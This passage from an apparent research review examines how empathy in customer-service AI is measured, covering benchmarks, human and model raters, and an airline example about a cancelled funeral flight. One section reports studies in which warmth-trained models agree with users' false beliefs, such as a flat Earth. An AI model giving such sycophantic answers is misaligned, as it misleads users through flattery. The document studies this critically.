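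The contrast was sharper when the system finished a chat without human help. Customers rated these chats 0.86 points lower than similar ones handled by people, yet they were no more likely to contact the service again. The researchers think the way the system communicated was probably responsible, which is plausible, but customers may also have rated it lower because it was software. Repeat contact is also a rough measure of success, because customers who give up don't contact the service again either. Customers rated only 17 percent of all chats, and they rated the service as a whole, not empathy specifically.

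The study does include a separate empathy scale, with three points:

1. a mechanical response
2. general or templated empathy
3. empathy tailored to the context of the chat

A language model scored the empathy of messages that human workers sent after taking over from the AI system, so the scores don't measure the system's own empathy. The next table shows changes relative to similar chats that people handled from the start.

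| Why a worker took over | Change in customer rating | Change in repeat contacts (percentage points) | Worker's empathy (1–3) | Worker's solutions (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request was beyond the system's ability | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.4 (not significant) | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| The worker chose to step in | −0.52 | −3.2 (borderline) | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| An algorithm detected frustration | −0.93 | +6.0 | 1.71 | 1.71 |

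Average empathy scores were nearly the same in all three rows, while customers' ratings differed by almost a full point. Workers who inherited a frustrated customer offered weaker solutions and took less initiative. An airline that tracked only its staff's empathy scores would have missed this problem. But these results don't show that empathy makes no difference to angry customers. The empathy averages are all below 2, so workers can't often have tailored their empathy to the customer, and those customers were already frustrated when the worker arrived.

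The scale's distinction between templated and tailored empathy is useful because few of the schemes in earlier sections make it. Reply A would get a 1, and "we're sorry for any inconvenience" would probably get a 2. A sentence that mentions the funeral could earn a 3, but so could reply C's whole paragraph, because the scale has no score for excessive empathy.

### Where the social side enters the score

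Another approach is to simulate an emotional customer and score only whether the system completes the task. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) contains 580 tasks in ten fields, including airlines, banking and remote medical care. A language model plays each customer with one of 22 emotions, such as annoyance or relief, combined with different degrees of politeness, urgency and trust. The emotion changes how the customer talks but not what they need.

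The system gets no credit for kindness itself, but a simulated customer who becomes dissatisfied, for instance after repeated unnecessary questions, can end the conversation, and the system then fails the task. This matches the view described at the start of the report, that the social side matters as far as it serves the task. Replies A, B and C would all pass if the traveller stayed to the end.

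The best model, GLM-5.3, completed 78.6 percent of tasks on average over three attempts, and 66.5 percent in all three. When a different language model played the customers, GLM-5.3's average fell to 51.9 percent. The score depends heavily on which model plays the customer, so it isn't a reliable forecast of performance with an airline's own customers. Since all the simulated customers were emotional, the totals don't show how many failures the emotion caused.

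Singh and colleagues also found that empathetic language went with lower task success for happy customers in every group of models, and for frightened customers in most groups. It went with slightly higher success in some settings, particularly with sad customers. Replies with empathetic language also contained more follow-up questions, and the researchers suspect that the extra talk took up time without advancing the task. They may be right, but difficult conversations could also prompt both more empathy and more questions.

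Ng and colleagues, whose simulated complaints appeared earlier, do score how the system treats people, using justice theory, which service researchers use to study how customers judge a company after something goes wrong. The theory's three kinds of fairness correspond to the three scores described earlier: interactional justice to treatment, procedural justice to process and distributive justice to outcome. The traveller might get a seat in time, which is a fair outcome, but still think the process unfair after having to explain the death to three different departments. The theory is useful partly because it counts the outcome as part of fair treatment, whereas most empathy scales leave it out.

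The overall score is the plain average of the three. Ng and colleagues separately record whether the customer accepted the resolution and how much discretionary compensation, or goodwill, the system offered. These are the airline results for four of the seven models:

| Model | Treatment | Process | Outcome | Average | Customer accepted | Goodwill offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.50 | 3.41 | 3.92 | 3.61 | 91.5% | 70.2 |
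| GPT-5 | 3.31 | 3.50 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 94.6% | 91.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 2.29 | 2.76 | 2.42 | 70.6% | 25.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.22 | 2.18 | 2.80 | 2.40 | 53.3% | 69.0 |

Llama and GPT-4o mini have almost identical fairness scores, but customers accepted Llama's resolutions far more often, and GPT-4o mini offered more than two and a half times as much goodwill. A company choosing between them would want to know about both differences, which the average doesn't show.

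In a further test, giving GPT-5 guidance on procedure raised both its treatment score, from 3.17 to 3.86, and its outcome score, from 3.83 to 4.07, while goodwill fell slightly. However, one language model gives all three fairness scores, so a halo effect could be raising them together here too.

### Three ways to report the results

**One weighted score.** A company that has to choose between two versions of its system needs a decision, and a weighted score provides one. Training needs something similar. LUSTER learned from a weighted sum of its two rewards, and in simulations this worked better for task success than either reward alone:

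| Reward during training | Task success | Average sentiment (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion only | 49.0% | 0.404 |
| Task success only | 56.9% | 0.339 |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 |

Training on both rewards beat training on success alone in both columns, so choosing between those two requires no weights. Weights matter when choosing between the first row and the last. Training on emotion alone gained 0.052 in sentiment and lost 9 percentage points of task success. It would be the better choice only if each 0.01 of sentiment were worth more than about 1.7 points of success, or 17 extra failed tasks in every thousand. Stating the weights this way is a good test of them, because a manager can judge whether the trade is acceptable.

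The main argument against a single score is that a high score for either task success or social behavior can offset a low score for the other, as when reply D scored nearly as high as C. A company can limit this by requiring a minimum level of task success before the social score counts. The weights also need a justification. Deriving them from user satisfaction, as PARADISE does, is less arbitrary than guessing, but satisfaction ratings have their own halo effect, and users often don't yet know about a mistake when they rate the system.

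Reporting task achievement and social ratings separately helps a company see what to fix. If the system makes the right bookings but gets low social ratings, the company can work on the wording and leave the booking software alone. Researchers don't have to justify weights for combining the scores, and readers with different priorities can use the same results. Separate scores seem the better default for published research.

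Separate scores for task achievement and emotional expression aren't enough to choose between two versions when one scores higher on the task and the other on emotion. They also may not show how often a conversation succeeds at both. Suppose two systems have identical scores: each gets 80 of 100 bookings right and expresses suitable emotion in 80 of 100 conversations. In the first system, these are the same 80 conversations. In the second, the 20 wrong bookings and the 20 unsuitable replies fall in different conversations, so only 60 customers get both a correct booking and a suitable reply.

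The evaluator can first check whether the booking was right, and give a social score for the emotion only if it was. This excludes D and leaves A, B and C to compare. Because all three have the same outcome, a halo effect from the outcome can't favour any of them. This method suits a company that considers a conversation a failure if the booking was wrong, even if the system was kind.

But it leaves out the customers who may need good treatment most, such as a traveller for whom no flight arrives in time. "Success" therefore has to mean that the system handled the request correctly, even if that meant refusing a refund, and not that the customer got what they wanted.

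Averaging social ratings over successful conversations only can also lower a system's score for solving harder problems. Suppose version 1 solves 60 easy requests out of 100, and those customers rate its manner 4.5 on average. Version 2 treats the same 60 customers equally well and also solves 30 difficult requests from angrier people, who rate its manner 3.6 on average. Its average among successful conversations is (60 × 4.5 + 30 × 3.6) / 90 = 4.2. Version 2 gets a lower rating, although no customer was better off with version 1. Comparing the two only on requests that both solved would remove this problem.

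An airline doesn't have to commit itself to one of these methods at the start if it keeps both judgements for each conversation. With invented results for 100 conversations, the record could look like this:

| | Emotion suitable | Emotion unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking correct | 72 | 13 | 85 |
| Booking wrong | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

The booking was correct in 85 percent of conversations, and the emotion was suitable in 81 percent. The emotion was suitable in 72 of the 85 conversations with correct bookings (about 85 percent) and 9 of the 15 with wrong ones (60 percent). With weights of 0.7 for the task and 0.3 for the emotion, the single score is 83.8. The table also gives the share of customers who got both a correct booking and suitable emotion. At 72 percent, it is the lowest of the overall figures and probably the closest to what the airline wants to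 know. The nine conversations with suitable emotion and a wrong booking are worth checking promptly, since those customers may not yet know that anything is wrong.

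## Do higher empathy scores mean more appropriate expression?

Most empathy scales treat more as better. A rater who gives a reply 5 out of 5 for sympathy can't record that they would have preferred a 3, and an average of 4.6 always ranks above an average of 4.1. A reply can express too much emotion as well as too little. Reply C expresses more sympathy than reply B, but a traveller with ten minutes to choose a flight may not want to read a paragraph of it.

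Empathy scores can still be a good guide to fit if all the systems in a comparison express too little. Imagine that travellers want two units of sympathy, and that each unit above or below costs one point of fit:

| Sympathy expressed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

In a study of replies with 0 to 2 units, sympathy and fit would be perfectly positively correlated. With 2 to 4 units, the correlation would be perfectly negative, and across all five levels there would be none. So evidence that "more empathy is better" from a comparison of chatbots that express little empathy doesn't apply to a system that already apologises in every message.

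### "Too little, about right, too much"

An "about right" scale, like the strength question in the earlier rating guide, asks people which side of the best level a reply is on. Food companies use such scales to find out whether a drink is too sweet. These are made-up answers from 100 travellers for each reply:

| | Too little | About right | Too much | Average empathy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
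| Reply B (one sentence) | 20 | 70 | 10 | 3.8 |
| Reply C (a paragraph) | 5 | 40 | 55 | 4.4 |

C wins on empathy, but B suits 70 travellers and C only 40.

An airline can then use penalty analysis to estimate how much each kind of misfit lowers average satisfaction. For excess, it subtracts the average satisfaction of people who chose "too much" from that of people who chose "about right", and multiplies the difference by the share who chose "too much". If people who found C too much averaged 3.6 for satisfaction and those who found it about right averaged 4.5, C's excess would lower average satisfaction by 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.5 points. If the 20 people who found B too cold were 0.5 points less satisfied than those who found it about right, B's shortfall would lower it by 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.1 points. Shortening C would then matter more than making B warmer. The calculation assumes that the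 misfit caused the dissatisfaction, but travellers in a hurry might have found C too long and been unhappy with the whole service anyway.

"About right" scales have other weaknesses. The middle answer is an easy choice for someone who didn't notice the emotion or doesn't care about it. Including an absurdly gushing reply can help detect this, because if many people call that "about right" too, they probably aren't reading closely. People may also answer "too much" because of C's length rather than its emotion, so it helps to ask about length separately. The question also covers only the strength of the emotion, so it can miss a reply that expresses a moderate amount of the wrong emotion, such as a cheerful reply to news of a death.

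### Emotion in service chatbots

Experiments in customer service show that the best level of emotional expression depends on who is speaking and who is listening. In *Bots with Feelings*, Han, Yin and Zhang (2022) tested whether positive emotion helps a chatbot as much as it helps a human employee. Mitchell (2023) describes one of the experiments in the *Wall Street Journal*. The researchers randomly assigned 155 students to a human agent or a chatbot, and in each case the agent either expressed positive emotion or didn't. The plain version used lines such as "I am handling your request today," and the cheerful version "I am delighted to handle your request today!" All the agents made clear whether they were human.

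Cheerfulness raised average satisfaction with the human agents from 5.86 to 6.57 on a seven-point scale but made no significant difference for the chatbots. In the Delve podcast *Why Friendly AI Chatbots Don’t Always Deliver Five-Star Customer Service* (2023), Elizabeth Han attributes the chatbot result to two effects that cancel out. Positive emotion can be contagious, but it also conflicts with the expectation that machines don't feel anything.

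The researchers then separated customers who expect a casual, personal exchange ("communal") from those who mainly want to get the job done ("exchange-oriented"). Mitchell gives these averages for the chatbots:

| Customers | Rating | Plain chatbot | Cheerful chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communal | Service quality | 5.22 | 6.11 |
| Communal | Satisfaction | 5.46 | 6.35 |
| Exchange-oriented | Service quality | 6.43 | 5.86 |
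| Exchange-oriented | Satisfaction | 6.71 | 6.28 |

Cheerfulness raised one group's satisfaction by 0.89 points and lowered the other's by 0.43, so if the groups were the same size, average satisfaction would rise by only 0.23 points. However, the experiments tested delight at handling a request, not sympathy for a loss, and someone who finds such delight silly may still welcome sympathy.

In *Blame the Bot*, a study of humanlike chatbots and angry customers, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) first analyzed 461,689 chats between a telecommunications company's customers and its chatbot, which had a name, a cartoon portrait and a page listing its likes and dislikes. Customers rated about 7.5 percent of the chats. The researchers counted how often customers used the chatbot's name, as a sign that they were treating it like a person, and detected anger with a word list. Using the name was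 associated with lower satisfaction among angry customers, but not among those who showed no anger. This is fairly weak evidence by itself, because the interaction between name use and anger was barely statistically significant and a frustrating chat may have caused some of the anger.

The follow-up experiments are more convincing. In one, 197 people imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. For half of them, the story also included shipping delays and a runaround from customer service, to make them angry. They then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", which had a portrait and called itself "I". The researchers ran an otherwise identical experiment with a story meant to cause sadness. Participants gave these average ratings, out of five stars:

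| Customer's mood | Automated center | "Jamie" | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 2.58 | 2.09 | Yes |
| Neutral | 3.16 | 3.44 | No |
| Sad | 1.90 | 2.53 | Yes |

The same design therefore pleased sad customers and annoyed angry ones. A customer could easily be both sad and angry, for example just after an airline cancels their flight to a funeral.

Crolic and colleagues attribute the angry customers' reaction to disappointed expectations. Before another chat, people expected more of Jamie than of the automated center (5.50 versus 4.94 on a seven-point scale), but afterwards they rated the performance of the two about equally. When the chatbot clearly solved the problem, angry participants thought equally well of the company whichever version they had used. The harm also disappeared when the chatbot warned people in advance not to expect too much. For an airline, this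 suggests that a humanlike manner is riskiest when the system can't do much to help.

These experiments varied how human the chatbot seemed, and Jamie expressed no more sympathy than the automated center. They also used scripts and drop-down menus. The experiments by Han, Yin and Zhang date from 2019 and 2020, according to McGill University's research summary *Bots with feelings*. Customers may be less surprised by a friendly chatbot now, but the 2026 studies by Cox and colleagues and by Singh and colleagues still found mixed results for supportive language.

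### A formula that raters like

In other settings, empathy and appropriateness do seem to rise together. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, collected 593 replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Three language models wrote 303 of them, and 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote the other 290. Then 500 people, who weren't told who had written the replies, each rated four to eight of them for empathy and appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 5.

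The models scored higher than the human writers for both empathy and appropriateness. The empathy result fits two reviews that Gueorguieva and colleagues cite, in which people found AI replies more empathic than human ones in all 19 comparisons in one review and 13 of 15 studies in the other.

To find out what the models were doing, the researchers labelled each phrase with one of ten tactics, such as restating the person's situation, reassuring them that their feelings are normal, or giving advice. Most of the models' replies followed one template. They might open with an expression of emotion ("I'm so sorry to hear that"), then restate the situation and validate the person's feelings, perhaps more than once. Then they gave advice and information, linked it back to the person's situation, and added some encouragement or another reassurance along the way. The researchers found the template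 in the first set of replies and then tested it on answers to 1,000 other posts:

| Writer | Average empathy | Replies that fit the template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4.20 | 90.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.18 | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.14 | 85.1% |
| People with relevant degrees | 3.71 | 40.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (second set) | not rated | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o (second set) | not rated | 68.9% |
| Qwen3 32B (second set) | not rated | 59.9% |
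| Reddit users (second set) | not rated | 6.4% |

In the funeral example, the template would produce something close to reply C: "I'm so sorry for your loss. Having a flight cancelled on the way to a funeral must be overwhelming, and it's completely understandable to feel upset. Here are three flights that arrive in time."

A formula like this can do well when replies are rated singly because it contains most of what raters look for and is rarely wrong for the mood. Replies written by people vary more, so some will be better than the formula and others much worse, which lowers their average. Raters judging single replies also have little chance to notice that the formula repeats.

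But the study doesn't show that the template caused the high ratings, because the instructions also differed. The models were told to write an "appropriate and empathic" reply as a peer supporter, while the people were told to write as a close friend. It would help to test whether the 40 percent of human replies that fit the template were rated higher than the rest. The posts also came from people asking for support, and someone asking for a refund may want only the last part of the template.

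Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to notice the template after several conversations, but they didn't test this. Models from three developers use the template, so a traveller could get nearly the same sympathy from the airline, the hotel and the bank on the same day. If the traveller notices, "it's completely understandable to feel upset" may stop sounding like a response to their situation.

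However, people accept many stock phrases. Few would want a neighbour to replace "Sorry for your loss" with something original. Gueorguieva and colleagues raise the possibility that people will get used to the template and start to expect it from one another. I suspect short conventional phrases stay acceptable longer than long passages that sound personal, but nobody can tell from ratings of single replies.

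An airline could test this cheaply by showing one group ten replies that follow the template and another group ten varied replies, then asking both groups for ratings after the first, fifth and tenth. If ratings fall equally in both groups, the raters are probably getting tired. A steeper fall for the template would be evidence that repetition is the problem.

### Does warmth make models less accurate?

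A reply can also get a high empathy score while telling the user something false. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that training models for warmth can make them more likely to give false information and to agree with users' mistaken beliefs.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, then asked the original and warm versions questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions made more errors on all four tests, by between 4.9 and 8.6 percentage points. The gap grew when the user was sad or mistaken:

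| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's example, a user says "I'm feeling down about everything lately" and asks whether the Earth is flat, adding that they think it is. The warm model offers sympathy and then agrees that the Earth is flat. Expressions of anger or happiness did not significantly widen the gap.

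The researchers checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most tests of general ability, so training hadn't just made them less capable. The warm replies were shorter, but allowing for length only reduced the gap to 7.0 points. Most importantly, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

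In October 2026, Shi and colleagues, whose human ratings of empathy appeared earlier, published a reply to the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), which has a blunter title than the final version. Their main objection is that the training conversations may make a model less reliable whatever their tone. Long chats with ChatGPT are quite different from single factual questions, and training on one can make a model somewhat worse at the other.

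To test this, they trained three small models on 15,870 conversations of the same kind. One version of each model learned from the original replies and another from warm rewrites. These are the changes in score compared with the untrained model, in percentage points:

| Test | Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Original replies | −2 | −5 | −14 |
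| General knowledge | Warm replies | −6 | −9 | −5 |
| Common misconceptions | Original replies | −9 | −9 | −3 |
| Common misconceptions | Warm replies | −9 | −6 | −2 |
| Medical questions | Original replies | −2 | −3 | −10 |
| Medical questions | Warm replies | −3 | −4 | −9 |

Across these nine comparisons, performance fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 points after training on the warm ones, so warmth did not increase the average loss in this experiment.

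This is a serious challenge, but it doesn't explain why the cold models in the earlier study kept their accuracy. If training on the conversations themselves lowered accuracy, training on cold rewrites of them should have lowered it too. One possible reason for the difference is that Shi and colleagues trained on about ten times as many conversations, which gives a model more opportunity to lose other skills. Another is that Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for misconceptions and medicine, while Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the harm from warmth appears in open-ended answers, where a model can soften a correction or leave it out. On the general knowledge test, which was open-ended, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen lost four more points than the versions trained on the original replies, though DeepSeek showed the reverse.

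Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, the tone depended on the subject: direct for mathematics, firm for resisting mistaken opinions, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Most of the damage to accuracy disappeared in both versions. But warmth in every reply still lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says is true, and whether those beliefs are true:

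| Model | Before training | Warm in every reply | Tone matched to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Sycophancy also remained very high. Matching the tone to the subject raised the share of Llama's answers that resisted the user's opinion from 3.7 to just 9.6 percent. The training experiments used only small models, so their results may not apply to the much larger ones that companies can now use.

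The researchers also added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions. Honesty scores rose, but medical reasoning got worse in five of six cases. The untrained Llama fell from 43 to 29 percent correct, and it sometimes referred people to crisis support instead of answering. A booking system would make the same mistake if it responded to a customer who mentioned a funeral with a grief helpline number instead of flights.

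The two teams disagree about whether warmth causes the loss of accuracy, but neither result supports making every reply warmer. Shi and colleagues compared untrained, warm and tone-matched models on six automatic measures of empathy. The warm version came first in 17 of 18 comparisons, so a company that chose by empathy alone would nearly always have picked the style that did worst on honesty.

Ibrahim and colleagues note that their results may overstate the danger if people rarely combine personal disclosures, emotions and factual questions in one message. That combination is fairly common in customer service. The traveller might write, "My father died and I'm desperate to get there. Forty minutes is enough to change planes, isn't it?" A warm "Yes, you'll be fine" could score well for empathy but, if wrong, cause the traveller to miss the funeral.

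### Should a system display empathy at all?

Some critics would say that a system should display no empathy at all. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite scholars who argue that AI has no emotions and so can't truly empathise. If they are right, "I'm so sorry" is misleading even when the user likes it. Alba Curry and Amanda Cercas Curry argued in 2023 that soothing people's emotions also has consequences, because emotions guide what people do. A traveller's anger about a cancelled flight may be justified, and it may lead them to claim compensation. The airline has an interest in calming them down, and doing so could raise the system's empathy score.

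High user ratings don't answer this objection, since people can enjoy something that misleads them or works against their interests. Evaluators can test only parts of the objection, such as whether users believe the system has feelings, or whether those who receive more sympathy claim less of the money they are owed.

The usual answer, in line with Clavel, Labeau and Cassell, is that a system can't avoid making a social choice. If a traveller mentions a death and reply A lists flights without acknowledging it, many people will find the reply cold.

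But that doesn't mean the system has to express sorrow. "I've put the flights that arrive before the funeral first" takes account of the traveller's situation without claiming a feeling or trying to change theirs. The objection is strong against "I'm heartbroken for you" but much weaker against this sentence. Unfortunately, many empathy scales would score "I'm heartbroken for you" higher. PETS, for instance, gives credit for expressing emotions.

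### What to measure alongside empathy

Four additional checks would expose most misleadingly high scores:

| Check | How an airline could do it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Ask the same question plainly, with a sad remark and with a mistaken belief, then compare the answers with the airline's rules | The more empathic version makes more errors or agrees with more mistakes |
| Excess | Ask whether the emotion was too little, about right or too much | Empathy rises, but so does the share of "too much" |
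| Sincerity | Ask whether anything seemed false or put on, and have observers mark claims that software can't truthfully make | The empathy score depends on such claims |
| Repeated exposure | Have the same people rate several conversations or a series of replies | The lead over a plainer version shrinks or reverses |

The accuracy check should come first. It needs no customer ratings, and if the warmer version gives more travellers the wrong answer, the airline has good reason to reject it whatever its empathy score. The questions about excess and sincerity add only a minute to an existing survey. The airline should report their results separately for angry, sad and neutral customers, because these groups reacted differently to Jamie.

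Repeated exposure takes the most time to measure. It matters least for someone who contacts an airline once a year, and much more for frequent flyers and for any system that expresses sympathy several times in one conversation.

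## Can language models replace human raters?

Language models produced several of the ratings in earlier sections, such as the fairness scores for simulated complaints and the empathy scores for Alibaba's staff. Models cost far less than human raters. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) obtained about 17,800 judged conversations for roughly $541 in model fees, or three cents each.

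To use a language model as a judge, an evaluator writes a prompt containing a rubric, the conversation, and an instruction to score a reply or choose between two. The rubric lists the qualities to judge and describes what each score means. For the funeral replies, it might describe a 5 as "acknowledges the death briefly, then deals with the flight" and a 1 as "ignores the death or dwells on it". The model might return a 5 for B and a 2 for C, with a sentence of explanation. The explanation can sound convincing even when the score is wrong, so before relying on the model, the evaluator compares its answers with human labels for the same conversations.

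### GPT-4 in 2024

Early results were discouraging. In 2024, Xu and Jiang gave GPT-4 definitions of different kinds of expressed empathy and asked which ones a message contained. They also fine-tuned much smaller models, which means training them further on messages that people had labelled. These are the F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most of the right messages and raises few false alarms:

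| Messages | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to mental-health posts on Reddit | 45.5 (GPT-4) | 77.0 |
| Emotional support chats | 67.3 (GPT-4) | 75.1 |
| Customer service chats | 64.3 (Flan-T5-XXL) | 78.3 |

The customer service chats were private, so Xu and Jiang didn't send them to GPT-4. Only those chats had labels for perceived empathy, so the study doesn't show how well GPT-4 could judge perceived empathy. The fine-tuned model's 78.3 is an average over 20 labels, only four of which concern perceived empathy.

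GPT-4's low score on the Reddit replies may partly reflect the labels. A single crowd worker had labelled each reply. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three communication experts label 50 replies from the same collection, and compared their median rating with the crowd's labels and with those of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figures are weighted kappas:

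| Does the reply... | Crowd and experts | Gemini and experts | Gemini and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| express warmth or concern? | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| explore the person's experience? | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| communicate understanding? | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.31 |

On the last two questions, Gemini was closer to the experts than the crowd was, but scoring it against the crowd's labels would make it look poor. Fine-tuned models can learn a crowd's habits from thousands of labels, while a prompted model has to rely on the definition. GPT-4 may still have been a bad judge in 2024, but its score doesn't separate its own mistakes from the crowd's.

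### Models, experts and crowd workers

The full 2025 study covered 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. The experts answered 21 questions from four rating schemes. Gemini received guidance on empathic communication and three examples with expert scores. The experts co-wrote the paper, and one had trained with another, so they may have agreed more than unconnected experts would.

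The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the median of three experts' ratings, which is easier to match than one expert's ratings because it is steadier. Gemini's slightly higher kappa therefore doesn't mean that it outperformed an expert.

The results also varied a lot between questions:

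| What the raters judged | Experts with one another | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Gave practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Showed understanding of feelings | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Was appropriate and on-topic | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Dismissed the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Gemini did best on features visible in the wording, such as questions or advice. It did badly on dismissiveness and on appropriateness, where the crowd's ratings were much closer to the experts'. Each figure comes from only 50 conversations, but these weaknesses are worrying for an airline that wants to find tactless replies.

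Crowd workers also had trouble recognizing dismissiveness. When one supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts called it dismissive because it treated the person's problem as something everyone has. One crowd worker agreed, but others said it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding.

It's less clear that language models should imitate experts. In one of the four collections, the people who had shared their problems also rated the replies they received. On six questions about feelings such as being understood or accepted, their ratings had a median kappa of 0.33 with the crowd's and 0.11 with the experts'. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowd and the recipients may both have given generous ratings to be polite, which would inflate their agreement. Experts may also notice a careless phrase that a recipient forgives.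 Still, an airline that wants its customers to feel understood can't assume that a judge measures this just because it agrees with experts.

### Good rankings and poor close calls

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, tested a language-model judge against people's preferences. They first asked 968 people to comfort a character, played by GPT-4o, who had, for example, lost a job or a parent. GPT-4o then scored each person from 1 to 5 on six behaviours. The total adds the scores for encouraging the other person to talk, validating emotions and demonstrating understanding, and subtracts those for unsolicited advice, self-centred replies and dismissiveness.

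The researchers also had a model make 50,000 pairwise comparisons of conversations and used the results to rank them with Elo, the rating method used for chess players. They showed 150 people ten pairs each and asked, "Which conversation would make someone sharing a trouble feel more heard?" The human ranking of 150 conversations correlated at 0.85 with the model's pairwise ranking and at 0.75 with its rubric totals.

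When two conversations differed by one point on the rubric, people chose the higher-scored one only 51 percent of the time. This rose to 73 percent when the gap was five points and 93 percent when it was ten.

A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose people rank ten conversations from 1 to 10, and the model swaps every pair of neighbours:

| People's rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
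|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's rank | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 9 |

Each conversation is one place out, so the squared differences add up to 10 and the rank correlation is

1 − (6 × 10) / (10 × 99) ≈ 0.94

The model puts 40 of the 45 possible pairs in the right order, but only four of the nine adjacent pairs, about what chance would give.

The researchers chose conversations from every part of the model's ranking, which made a high correlation easier to reach in the real sample. Each conversation also appeared in about 20 human choices, so individual quirks partly cancelled out in the ranking, though not in a single choice between two similar conversations.

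Two versions of an airline's system will often be similar. With thousands of chats, a one-point difference in their average scores could be statistically significant and still be too small for people to notice. The automatic measures that Shi and colleagues tested had the same problem with pairs of similar systems.

### The definition inside the rubric

The 150 people in that study had no rubric, so their choices are some evidence that GPT-4o's rubric describes things people value in a conversation about a personal problem. But a judge can apply a rubric accurately even if the rubric measures the wrong thing.

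After their conversations, 87 percent of the supporters said they had shown "quite a bit" or "very much" that they understood the other person. GPT-4o rated only 9 percent as doing this effectively. Kumar and colleagues conclude that people overestimate their own skill. That is probably true, but the supporters also answered a broader question than the rubric, which defined demonstrating understanding as paraphrasing what the other person had said. A system that tells the traveller "this lands three hours before the service" shows that it has understood the problem, but might get a low score because it doesn't paraphrase what the traveller said.

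The effect of the definition is even clearer in a rubric for emotional appropriateness by Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sentipolis*. They simulate a small town of 25 characters whose emotions carry over from one conversation to the next. They tell the judge to penalise replies that are "overly formal, overly polite, template-like" and give "You're a lifesaver" as an example of natural warmth.

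That makes sense for neighbours chatting in a shop. But if a bank customer reports a stolen card, one system might reply, "We have blocked your card. We are sorry for the distress this has caused," and another, "Oh no, that's awful! Don't worry, I've got you, it's blocked." The second would probably score higher on this rubric, but many customers would trust the first more. Fu and colleagues didn't intend the rubric for banks, but someone might wrongly use it there because its name, "emotional appropriateness", sounds like what a bank wants to measure.

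Their separate empathy rubric would transfer better. In it, they tell the judge not to reward generic sympathy, or empathy that gets in the way when someone wants practical help. They also suggest a neutral score, such as 5 out of 10, for conversations with no emotional content. An airline would have to leave those conversations out of its average. Otherwise, a system that scored 8 in emotional chats would average 5.3 overall if a tenth of chats were emotional and 6.5 if half were, with no change in its behavior.

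Using human raters doesn't necessarily reveal a bad definition of appropriateness. Fu and colleagues had trained linguists score some conversations with the same rubrics the model used. For appropriateness, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.774 among the linguists and 0.626 between people and the model. This suggests that both can follow the instructions. Linguists who applied the rubrics to a bank's conversations would also penalise polite replies.

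A rubric for companionship can reward the opposite of what a task-oriented system should do. Huang and colleagues score "advice restraint", or knowing when not to give advice. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on this ten-point scale, and an instruction to listen instead of solving the problem raised its score by 3.46. Although someone who wants comfort may well prefer restraint, a traveller with a cancelled flight wants a solution.

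### Judging from a simulated user's viewpoint

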